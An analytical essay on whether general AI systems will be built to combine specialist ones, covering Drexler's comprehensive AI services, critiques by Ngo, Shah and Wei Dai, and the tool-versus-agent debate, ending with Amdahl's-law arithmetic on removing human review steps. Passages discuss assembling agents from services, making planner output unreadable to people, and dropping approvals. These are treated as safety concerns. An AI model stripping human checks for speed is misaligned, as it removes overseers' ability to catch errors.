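# Will general AI systems be built to combine the work of specialist ones, and when?

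## The question and the argument from the limits of human understanding

A specialist AI system is built or trained for one kind of task, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shape of a protein. A generalist system handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically built it for. Chat assistants that draft letters, fix computer programs and explain tax forms are familiar examples. Both kinds of system exist and keep improving. It is much less clear who or what will combine the specialist systems' results, and whether the need to combine them will lead people to build more general systems than they otherwise would.

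Someone planning a week's walking in the Alps might use one app to forecast the weather, another to find routes, and a third to translate the village bus timetable. Each app does its job well, but the walker has to combine their results to work out that Thursday's storm will close the high path, that the valley path takes too long for them to catch the last bus, and that it makes sense to swap Thursday with Friday. Integration means combining results from several fields or systems into one answer, plan or action. A human step is a point in the process where a person must read, judge or carry out what an AI system produced. The walker's human step takes an evening with a map, but in a laboratory or a hospital the delay can matter much more.

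Software could take over the walker's job in two ways. In merging, developers train one model to do the forecasting, route planning and translation that the three apps did. In coordination, a general model (the coordinating model) calls the separate specialists, reads their output and puts the plan together.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has shown interest both in replacing separate systems with a single model and in combining different models or tools. Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a podcast page from an investment firm, describes Omni, a single model that Google built to replace several separate systems. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's head, had suggested before Google released its Gemini models that systems able to use specialised tools for different tasks could be essential to reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI).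 More recently, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview before an audience of start-up founders, he imagined household robots that run small models locally and delegate to a large model in the cloud only in certain circumstances.

The boundary between the two routes may also shift. Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, predicts that in about twelve months models will take over the functions of today's "harnesses", the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. He works for a company that sells models, so his forecast deserves some skepticism. Even if he is right, models would replace the hand-written coordinating software, and the specialists it calls could well survive.

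### Who or what does the driving

People who say that hard problems will "drive" the building of general systems can mean different things. They may mean that companies will respond to demand from customers who cannot combine specialist work themselves and will pay for a system that can. They may mean that each developer will build a general system because its rivals will, whether or not customers have asked for one. Or they may mean that AI systems will make the choice. An agent, which is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps, might find that its task needs a general system to combine specialist work, and build one.

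These causes would produce different evidence. If demand is the cause, spending should follow unsolved integration problems, and a firm whose customers are happy with specialist systems should not go on to build a general one. If rivalry is the cause, firms should keep building general systems even at a loss, and ease off when their competitors credibly do. To show that AI systems are the cause, someone would have to identify an agent with real freedom over what gets built, and a general design that the agent chose and its operators did not.

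DeepMind's history fits the demand story rather badly, because the company seems to have been driven by one founder's ambition and supported by a patient owner. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that investors were "quite confused" by his 2010 business plan, which was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. He added that he would have pursued the work in a university if the company had come to nothing. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million and, according to *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018), did not expect it to turn a profit quickly.

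By 2026 conditions had changed. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the technology was arriving in a ferociously competitive environment, and he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. There was also demand, since Gemini or something related to it is now in more than a dozen Google products with at least a billion users each. But few of those users are working on problems like curing Alzheimer's disease, and Hassabis told Y Combinator that the products need speed and low cost above all.

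So the cause can change over the life of a single company. The argument from the limits of human understanding fits best with the explanation from demand, because it gives a reason why a general system would be useful. Rivals or agents might then act on that reason too.

### The argument

Put as premises, it runs like this:

1. Many of the most valuable unsolved problems cross several fields.
2. One person can absorb only so much, and the amount there is to absorb keeps growing.
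3. Specialist systems multiply the results that somebody has to combine.
4. Teams of people lose information when they divide the work among themselves.
5. So a system that can hold the whole problem at once becomes worth building.

The first four claims are empirical, and evidence can bear on each separately. Even if all four are true, the conclusion follows only if the general system also beats the best alternative arrangement of people and specialists by enough to cover its cost.

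Hassabis has made versions of this case for about a decade. His early Financial Times essay, *The mind in the machine* (2017), gives climate change, macroeconomics and Alzheimer's disease as examples of problems so complex that "even the world's top scientists, clinicians and engineers can struggle" to master the details. The following year he told Whipple that on such problems "we seem to be making almost no progress", and that only an exponential improvement in human behaviour or in technology would change that. He was not relying on human behaviour to improve. At Stanford he gave a personal reason, saying that there were too many big questions for one lifetime, so he set out to build a tool that would help the best experts in every field work faster.

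Hassabis and Manyika (2026) come closest to the point about crossing fields in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. Hassabis says he admires Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci because they saw no boundaries between subjects. He expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant domains, with AI helping to find what they have in common.

Parts of the same conversation support a sceptical view. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, a much more demanding standard than "generalist system" as defined above. He grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, because time, memory and information are limited. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that, roughly, no single learning method does best across every possible problem. For the next decade or so, he expects human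 experts to supply the hypotheses while AI makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient, so people would still be the ones combining the specialist work.

The problems that motivate him also don't quite match the kind he says current methods suit. He looks for problems with a vast space of possible combinations, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the shape of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein structure prediction had all three, and his laboratory's specialist system, AlphaFold, succeeded at it. Macroeconomics does not obviously have the third, since people disagree about what an economy ought to maximise. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can solve a well-posed piece of a hard problem, but only weak evidence that it can put the pieces together.

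### How much one person can absorb

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) worked out how the limits of individual minds should affect invention and tested his predictions against data. He starts from the observations that inventors are born with little knowledge and absorb it at a limited rate, and that the frontier of knowledge they have to reach keeps moving outward. An inventor can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which makes her depend on colleagues for the rest. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

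For evidence Jones used 2.1 million patents that the United States issued between 1975 and 1999.

- Team size: the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the number went up in every one of 36 technological categories.
- Age: a public-records website gave him birth dates for about 56,000 inventors. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
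- Specialisation: he followed inventors who worked alone and checked how often their next patent fell in a different field. The probability of a jump declined steadily.

He also compared fields with one another. He estimated how much knowledge a patent builds on by counting the earlier patents it cites, the ones those cite, and so on. Fields whose patents built on more knowledge had larger teams and more specialized inventors, but age at first patent was about the same in every field. Jones explains this by assuming that people choose their field and move between fields until expected incomes are equal. Nobody will then accept much more training in one field than in another, so people in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly instead.

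The age sample was not random, as Jones acknowledges, and the number of names on a patent could grow for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as changing habits of sharing credit. A more basic objection comes from *Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay: new discoveries often replace old knowledge, and then nobody has to learn the old material any more. Once astronomers had the Copernican model, improving it meant changing circles to ellipses, and the machinery of Ptolemy's earth-centred system was no help with that. (Copernicus kept some epicycles of his own, so the break was less clean than the example suggests.)

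The objection seems right about particular episodes, but Jones's trends already include the effect of whatever inventors were able to forget. Between 1975 and 1999, inventors started later and worked in larger teams despite it. Still, an AI system might find a simplifying idea that makes a field small enough for one person again, which would weaken the case for a general integrator.

Jones's figures are good support for the claim that one mind is often too small, but they give little evidence on whether a few minds together are too small. The average team had only 2.33 people, and three people, Hoff, Mazor and Faggin, did produce the microprocessor.

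Specialist AI adds to the volume of results that people would have to absorb. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over several decades when DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them. Hassabis says his team then predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science in about a year, which is roughly 1,300 predictions for every structure in the original set. No one will ever read through them all, but it isn't clear that anyone needs to. According to McDowell's transcript, some three million researchers use AlphaFold, and Hassabis compares looking up a structure to doing a Google search. A researcher interested in one protein doesn't have to combine its structure with all the others. Growth in output strengthens the argument only where someone has to combine many outputs to get an answer.

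### What goes missing between specialists

The best-known example of knowledge that went unnoticed because it was split between fields comes from *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a 1986 paper by Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small arteries of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. One group of medical papers reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clumped too readily, and blood vessels that constricted too much. Another group, by researchers studying diet and heart disease, reported that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump, and relaxed blood vessels.

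The two groups of papers scarcely cited each other. Swanson read both and inferred from them that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In such cases, one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and nobody has connected A with C because nobody reads both. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a small double-blind trial in which fish oil lengthened the time patients could stand the cold before an attack, though only in those whose Raynaud's was not caused by an underlying disease.

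The fish-oil case shows that a medically useful connection can go unnoticed in published papers, which supports the premise about dividing the work. But each step was easy, and combining the findings took no unusual power of comprehension once one man had read the two sets of papers side by side. Others had lacked an occasion to do so. The case therefore supports better search at least as much as it supports a system that can hold a whole problem.

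Kyrtin Atreides makes the stronger claim that the whole really is too big for people to understand. In *The Human Governance Problem* (2023), he argues that as fields deepen, specialists' roles narrow and gaps open between the roles. Talk between specialists closes these gaps only partly, because "much is lost in the communication process". When a system outgrows people's cognitive bandwidth, roughly the amount of information they can actively work with, they simplify, which lets in bias. His examples come from government. The United States tariff schedule for 2022 ran to 4,334 pages, and bills before Congress often approach or exceed a thousand. The states of the American South-West have allocated 15 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year since 1922, more than the river carries on average.

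His remedy is an AGI that can expand its own capacity to fit the problem. It would advise governments and leave the decisions to them. He argues that such systems could also share stored knowledge directly, without losing some of it as people do in conversation.

Atreides works at a laboratory that was preparing systems of this kind. The paper contains no measurement of how much is lost when specialists talk to each other, which is the number its argument most needs. Some of its examples also seem to support a different conclusion. Noticing that 15 million is more than the river's flow doesn't require much bandwidth, and the states' failure to correct the figure seems to have been more a failure to agree, which a better adviser would not necessarily have fixed.

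He also quotes Friedrich Hayek's point that the relevant facts about an economy are never available to a single mind. But Hayek concluded in 1945 that nobody needs to have them all, because prices carry enough information for people who each know a little to adjust to one another. If that is a fair model of how hard problems get solved, an integrator that holds all the facts is the wrong goal.

Atreides calls specialisation inevitable and proposes many AGI systems in close communication, each with a different perspective, rather than a single all-purpose mind. Hassabis thinks every finite system must specialise somewhat. Both therefore expect specialists to persist in some form, and their disagreement with sceptics is mostly about how those specialists are connected. If handovers lose as much information as Atreides thinks, that should worry anyone who favours coordination, because a coordinating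 model that exchanges short text summaries with its specialists will lose information for much the same reasons a committee does. Merging the specialists would avoid some of that loss.

### Where the argument can fail

Even with the first four premises granted, there are at least four ways for the conclusion not to follow.

The problem may decompose into parts that people or systems can work on separately and then join. Ten parts have 45 possible pairwise interactions. If all 45 matter, someone has to keep track of the whole, but if only three or four do, a few agreed handovers are enough. Hassabis relies on this in his own work. He eventually wants to simulate a whole cell, which he thinks is about ten years off, and his team is starting with the nucleus because it is relatively self-contained. He told Y Combinator that the trick is to find a "slice of the complexity" whose inputs and outputs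 one can approximate, and then ignore the rest. Eric Drexler applies a similar idea to the whole economy, proposing many bounded AI services in place of one general agent. The biggest uncertainty here is probably how often valuable problems can be divided this way, which is hard to settle by reasoning alone.

A person may need only a short list of options. A minister choosing flood defences does not have to understand hydrology, construction costs and insurance in depth if somebody gives her three workable schemes with a price and a risk for each. People often run large organisations this way. But someone must prepare the list. A specialist system can do that when the options come from one field, but when each option involves several fields, whoever prepares the list has to combine them, and that may be a general system.

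Integration may itself be a specialist task. Swanson later worked with Neil Smalheiser to develop Arrowsmith, a program that takes two separate sets of medical papers and lists the terms they share, so that a researcher can look for an idea that connects them. It isn't a general system, because it handles only one kind of combining and leaves the judgement to its user. Similar programs might be built to combine information about weather for a walker, drug candidates for a chemist and bids for an airline. If there were many such programs, there would be plenty of integration but little pressure to build general systems. Those who expect general systems can reply that people keep needing new combinations for which no one has built a program, and that a general system would be useful in those cases.

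Finally, customers may not pay enough to cover the cost of a generalist system. They would compare it with the next-best arrangement, which is usually a mix of specialist systems and people, and people who combine specialist work for a living are often quite good at it. A generalist system does have one large advantage, since its developer pays to build it once and can spread the expense over thousands of different problems. But some of the problems on Hassabis's list, especially climate change, have no single customer who would pay what a solution is worth.

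Running costs matter as well. Hassabis doubts that running a model will ever be essentially free, because people will find uses for whatever capacity exists. But he also expects the abilities of a leading model to appear in very small ones within six months to a year. If that pace holds, a general integrator that is too expensive for a given job now might become affordable fairly soon, and in those cases cost would only delay its use.

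## Drexler's proposal: many bounded services instead of one general agent

If most hard problems decompose well, a large enough collection of specialist systems could do general work without anyone building a general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report of about 200 pages for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued against a picture of advanced AI, then common among people who worried about it, in which research leads to a single AGI agent that learns and acts across every field, rewrites itself to become more capable, and pursues goals of its own. He thought people had borrowed this picture from human minds. He looked instead at what AI developers were selling, mostly services such as translation, image recognition and search, and asked what would result if those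 kept improving and multiplying.

### From one service to all of them

Rohin Shah's (2019) summary of Drexler's report defines a service as a system that performs a particular task, with bounds on what it produces, the resources it uses and how long it takes. These bounds don't limit what the system can know. In Drexler's favourite example, translation, a good translator needs some chemistry, history and psychology, because people write about all of them. Drexler has no objection to a translation service knowing far more than any person does, since its job still ends when the text is translated. His "service" is therefore a broader notion than a specialist system with specialist knowledge, and much of the later dispute depends on how broad a service can be.

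Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compares the idea to the history of machines. One human body can run, lift and fight, because evolution had to fit all three abilities into the same animal. Engineers were free to build the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each outperforms the body at one task.

Drexler argues that developing a new service is itself a task that AI services can perform, so they can fill the gaps a fixed catalogue would leave. He breaks the work into interpreting a request, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. He expects AI to take over these steps gradually. He reasons that AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI gradually automates human tasks in general, it will gradually automate AI research too. His evidence in 2019 was modest. Programs could already search for better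 network designs, but people had to define the search space, and he expected that to continue for some time.

Drexler's proposal separates developing AI systems from the services those systems provide. A translation service doesn't need to include the tools for building AI systems, and developers can test a finished service before they release it. An AGI agent would combine development and service, changing itself while it worked.

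The services also need a way to find each other. Deep-learning systems often represent words, pictures or products as vectors (lists of numbers), and training places similar things close together. Drexler suggests doing the same with tasks and services. The system turns a request into a vector q, gives each service a vector k, and prefers the services with the highest cosine similarity,

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|),

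which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Take a toy version with one dimension for images and one for language. A request to caption a photograph might be (0.8, 0.6). An image labeller at (1, 0) scores 0.8, a translator at (0, 1) scores 0.6, and a captioning service at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and gets the job. A real version would use many more dimensions, for things like how quickly the answer must arrive and whether a mistake would be dangerous. Scale doesn't look like an obstacle, since Drexler cites an algorithm that could already find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

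Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with broader services as larger tiles. When no service covers a task, it goes to a system that can train new services on demand, which uses more resources and adds some delay. If that fails too, the task goes to AI research systems, which can look for new architectures and data.

Matching of this kind finds the right service for a task that one service can do, but it doesn't divide a big job into such tasks. The walker in the Alps could use it to find a forecaster, a route planner and a translator, but nearest-neighbour search would not connect Thursday's storm to the choice of bus.

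Drexler relies on services whose job is to coordinate other services, an arrangement he models on large organisations. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and different people can learn these at the same time because the subjects depend very little on each other. Whoever runs the company has to know some of each, but the knowledge needed to manage the whole overlaps only slightly with the knowledge each specialist uses. He thinks broad AI systems will be organised the same way, for the same reasons.

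### The same machinery inside the agent

Drexler's central claim is that whatever goes on inside an AGI agent must be equivalent to a full range of services plus the mechanisms that coordinate them. People who expect such an agent tend to imagine that it will combine its abilities fluently, and they count that as an advantage over a collection of separate services. Drexler argues that calling the system one agent hides the services and mechanisms inside it without explaining how they work. If a breakthrough in machine learning made this integration possible inside an agent, he adds, people who build services could use it too.

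In Drexler's view, packaging everything as one agent removes none of the difficulty and adds new problems. The agent's goals have to motivate every useful task and no harmful ones. Testers can't examine one component, such as a model of human preferences, separately from a system that may have reasons to deceive them. Engineers also find it harder to follow the ordinary good practice of checking one system's proposals against those of independent competitors.

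Drexler writes that the "C" in "comprehensive AI services" is effectively the same as the "G" in "AGI", so he isn't predicting that AI will stay narrow. A complete set would include a service that coordinates the others and gives the user a single, seamless interface, which could make it look very much like a helpful general agent from the outside. He says that integrated, extensible services would be general artificial intelligence, but he rejects the assumption that general intelligence, once well integrated, has to be a single agent.

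Drexler's position is almost impossible to refute on capability, because by definition the services could do anything useful that an agent could do. It is much less useful to a company judging which arrangement will be cheaper or work better. The parts of a single network can exchange rich signals that nobody designed or has to read, whereas separate services can communicate only through their interface, which may leave out something important if people designed it.

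### Ngo's replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, replied that January in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. For instance, an AI system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. His doubts are about the more powerful systems that come afterwards. He thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

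He uses the post he was writing as an example. He had to keep a holistic impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time he was writing it. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could divide up the task of understanding a high-level idea. He also doesn't see how a single service that did all the understanding would work with separate services that wrote essays or did AI safety research.

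Suppose the understanding service sends a summary to the writing service, which reaches the fourth paragraph and finds that two of the claims seem to conflict. It sends a query and receives a corrected summary, which may make the second paragraph wrong too. If this happens every few sentences, the two services need so much of each other's information that there is little point in keeping them separate.

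Ngo accepts that a general system may well have modules. He objects to requiring that people specify, or even be able to understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. He says that people aren't clever enough to work out the best internal structure, and that learned representations were already outperforming human-made ones on fairly simple tasks. If Drexler loosened the requirement and counted any part that does useful computation as a service, each lobe of the human brain would also be a service, and describing a brain that way doesn't make it any safer.

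Another argument for a single general system is efficiency. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services also need similar faculties, putting them into one system would probably be more efficient than rebuilding them for each service. It would be more efficient still if that system could pick up new tasks as fast as a person can, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo says such a system would no longer be a service, but the kind of AGI that people usually worry about.

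In his last main argument, he assumes that Drexler's full set of bounded modules exists and asks what would combine them. Making them perform well on new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world. A system trained to do this for arbitrary tasks would also need strong planning, and probably very long training episodes, so that it could carry out a complex plan and monitor its progress. An overseer in charge of a year's work has to remember what it has done, unlike a translator, which can forget each page after finishing it. If the overseer is directed at goals, it can use all of the modules to pursue those goals.

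Ngo also points out that the only general intelligence we know of belongs to a species of individuals with open-ended goals. Researchers are used to thinking about such individuals, so they may favour building one even if another design is equally good. He adds that the pursuit of efficiency may push people out of the process until the narrow systems consolidate into a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this outcome would be dangerous.

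I find the human example weak because Alexander's point about the body applies to it. Evolution could not keep a planner in one place and a mathematician in another.

### Autonomy and generality are separate questions

Drexler accepts that AI could have integrated general capabilities, and denies only that they must come as a single autonomous agent. Some of Ngo's arguments are much more relevant to that narrower claim than others.

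Ngo's essay example does little to challenge Drexler's proposal. One service could read the sources, form an overall impression, write the essay and stop, using the same breadth of knowledge that Drexler allows his translator. But a service broad enough to write well about AI safety could probably also write well about tax law or whale migration, which makes it a generalist system by any ordinary standard. Alexander raises similar cases, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, which offers few past examples to train on and requires something like common sense. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that these jobs may need new designs that can reason across many domains and learn as they work, but still calls the result a service. Ngo's example therefore supports the view that people will have reason to build general systems, and Drexler need not dispute it.

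Drexler can also accept learned interfaces. His report allows components to be distinct and still deeply integrated in how they represent information. In emails with Shah, he suggested that services could exchange vectors no person can read, and that developers could jointly train services that often work together. A commenter on Shah's summary gave an example in which text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator all use one language service, and each sends back its errors to improve the shared representation. This is somewhere between merging and coordination. Shah agreed that such arrangements were possible, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret as the services grew more integrated. One of Drexler's main reasons for thinking services safer was that people could see what passes between them, so he can match the performance of learned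 interfaces only by giving up part of his safety case.

One of Drexler's examples shows the problem. In a translation model from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of the model's thousands of small "expert" networks. Nobody assigned the experts subjects, but they specialised during training. Drexler takes this as evidence that dividing labour is useful even in a task that looks indivisible, and that seems fair. But the experts were parts of one model and learned together, and by his account their specialities were peculiar. This is close to what Ngo expected good modules to look like.

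The argument from shared faculties supports merging much more than it supports autonomy. Drexler can reply that services also share faculties when they all use a component that was trained once. A system for theoretical physics might do better by calling a strong mathematics service than by trying to discover the mathematics itself. Software skills, unlike human ones, are also easy to copy, so ten services that need the same skill don't each have to learn it. Ngo's added point about fast learning is harder to answer, because a system that picks up new tasks in the middle of a job has much less need of a separate process for building services. Even so, fast learning doesn't require autonomy, since a system could learn a task in a minute, do it and stop.

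The overseer is the biggest problem for Drexler's proposal, because a system that runs a long project by itself is an agent, whatever its developers call it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, and Drexler's report does say that high-level services would delegate to narrower ones. But something then has to combine the overseer's parts. The chain of delegation can end with a person, a general component that has a view of the whole project, or a fixed procedure such as a market or a rule book. Fixed procedures tend to work best on the kinds of problem they were designed for, which leaves a person or a general component to handle new ones.

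Drexler's model allows for limited agents with a stable design and a defined task. A coordinator with a budget, a deadline and no say over its next assignment would qualify. The overseer argument makes it likely that a system of services will include a general component that plans over long periods. But it doesn't show that this component must modify itself or have open-ended goals, the claim Drexler was mainly denying.

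### How densely fields connect

Much of this depends on how many connections there are between fields. Drexler told Shah that areas such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek, particle physics and traffic planning probably have few direct links, because of the tasks themselves rather than the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that human limits were the reason, but admitted he didn't know how to argue this further.

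If Drexler is right, a fairly thin coordinating layer would be enough for most problems. But the borders between fields may partly reflect how much one person can learn, as Shah argues, and a system without that limit would then find useful connections where people have never looked. Swanson found one such connection, between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, though we can't infer from a single case how common they are.

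Another commenter on Shah's summary proposed training two networks on different tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, then connecting their internal layers and measuring how large the weights on those connections become with further training. If the weights stay near zero, neither network contains anything useful to the other. This pair favours Drexler, though, because the tasks have little in common. Two neighbouring sciences would be a better test, since the argument for general integrators depends on problems that cross such fields.

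Shah's own forecast falls between the two men's. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. He expected well-integrated systems to replace them once there was enough data and computing power, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics. He treated whether the integrated systems would have long-term goals as a separate question, and thought it reasonable to predict that they would be specialised for bounded tasks. He was confident that he disagreed with Drexler about integration, but much less sure that they disagreed about goals.

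### Assembling an agent from services

Even if nobody needs a general agent, services might make one easy to build. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised this objection in the discussion under Shah's summary. Drexler hoped that responsible people would have time to use very capable services to prepare defences before any AGI agent appeared. Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't simply assemble an AGI from the available services, or use them to help design one, as soon as that became possible. The agent would then arrive at nearly the same time as the services, leaving no time to prepare. He later described how to build one by connecting a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and connecting both to the internet so that they could call on other services.

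Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call this an AGI agent. Nobody would have trained the whole assembly towards one goal, and what it pursued would depend on what people asked the planner to do. People could also read a plan before the system executed it, or check it against a model of what humans approve of. These differences are real, but a builder could remove them. Wei Dai had already suggested that someone in a hurry might remove the part that makes plans readable to people and have the planner write directly for machines. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone.

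Drexler concedes that services able to build AI systems at a superhuman level could presumably also build AGI agents, which would lower the barriers to creating them. He expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. His claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" is about practical incentives, and he grants that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition will still motivate people to build them.

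This weakens the proposal as a forecast. When something becomes cheap to build, even a weak motive is enough for somebody to build it, so a world full of good services could produce general agents even if Drexler is right that they add little. Alexander, who is sympathetic to Drexler, also suspected that a less effective system of services would create pressure to build the more effective agent, and said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler's answer has to be that the agent would not be more effective, which depends on the overhead of coordinating services.

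Wei Dai also argued that an AI service for judging how disruptive a new technology will be might need to be a general-purpose reasoner, because it would have little past data to learn from. A reasoner that good could replace many of the narrower services. The pressure to build general systems would then come from trying to provide the hardest service.

### Drexler after language models

A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Once GPT-4 was available, Drexler reviewed his report section by section and was fairly frank about what he had missed. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his services model fitted the situation quite well. General models make specialisation easier, he argued, because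 developers can adapt them to particular jobs through further training and instructions.

Drexler conceded more on the central claim. Language models showed how a single system could have broad abilities without the complexity he had expected. He wrote that this weakened his argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them.

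The concession seems right, though perhaps it should have gone a little further. Training one model on a great deal of text produced many abilities together, including translation and programming, and nobody had to build a system to connect them. Of Ngo's arguments, the one about shared faculties now looks like the best forecast, although we need evidence from commercial use to judge how well one general model does against several specialised ones. Drexler's narrower claim has held up better, because a language model that answers a question and stops is still providing a service, even though it has general abilities.

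He also predicted that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and come to work much like well-behaved general agents. By June 2025, Drexler was writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In a later essay there, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he claims that systems with many components have become dominant, that orchestrating them has become central, and that "agentic" workflows mostly organise work on defined tasks. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented Drexler's recent work as a shift from thinking about singular systems to thinking about an ecology.

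Drexler is judging his own forecast here, and his description fits more than one outcome. A compound system with twelve components might contain twelve different specialists, or the same general model twelve times with different instructions. Only the first would show that general models haven't replaced specialists. One could tell the two apart by replacing every component with the same general model and measuring how much worse the whole system gets. And if the generalist's specialised role is to coordinate the other services, companies that want those services to work together have a reason to build one. Drexler and Ngo could then agree that general systems will exist but still disagree about how long such a system should run without a person deciding what it does next.

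## Advice or action: what a human step costs

Waiting for a person's decision slows the work, but the person may catch a mistake or choose something the system would not have chosen. The delay also affects whether a person or software combines the specialist systems' results, because a company that removes the person doing that job needs software, often a generalist system, to take it over.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

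Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that even very general AI could leave decisions and action to people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised a research charity for assuming that any AGI would have to be an agent. He proposed tool AI instead, a system that only gives information or advice.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like it can change a setting and look at another. He described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays the result in a form people can use, while an agent carries out the action. Almost all existing software kept the two steps separate, or could do so, and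 he saw no reason why AGI should be different.

He didn't expect people to check everything forever. If a tool recommended collecting more data, for instance, people would approve each request at first. Once experience showed that some of these reviews were unnecessary, programmers could let the system skip them.

A system administrator who commented on the essay described doing much the same at work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible, because there is always more work to do. He made many errors before he learned to do this without making a mess.

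*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* also reproduces Karnofsky's answer to the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He said that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. But the administrator wasn't especially greedy or reckless; his tools became agents one approval at a time because he was busy.

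Gwern, an independent researcher who writes long essays on AI, replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues partly that people want to be at their destination rather than have excellent directions, so an agent that takes them there will usually beat a tool that tells them how to go. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that today's AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense.

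Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking, because the methods that let a system choose actions in the world also let it choose which data to examine, how long to compute, and when to look for more evidence. For example, a clinical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool and only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when not to act.

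Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagrees with Gwern about where agents will get their intelligence. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and that using only tools would mean missing some of the economic benefits. But he expects tools and agents to specialise rather than compete. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a very large model to make predictions from a fixed body of data. An agent would then get most of its intelligence from such a model, which he calls an "intelligence forklift".

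If Barak is right, the agent could be a fairly thin coordinating layer, much as Drexler hoped. But developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, and this has blurred the line between the forklift (the model) and its driver (the agent directing it). Barak's driver also doesn't have to be a person. A software driver would avoid waiting for a human, so his reply does little to weaken Gwern's economic argument.

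### The arithmetic of waiting

That economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a whole process becomes when they speed up one part of it:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a 10-hour job consists of 8 hours of analysis and 2 hours in which a person reads the results and decides what to do. If a machine does the analysis ten times faster, p is 0.8 and s is 10, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1 / 0.2, so no machine can make the job more than 5 times faster while the person still takes 2 hours.

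The same figures show why removing the person becomes more tempting as the machine improves. The table assumes that the machine decides instantly once it takes over the decision.

| Speed of the analysis | Hours with the human step | Hours without it | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 | 0.08 | 26 times |

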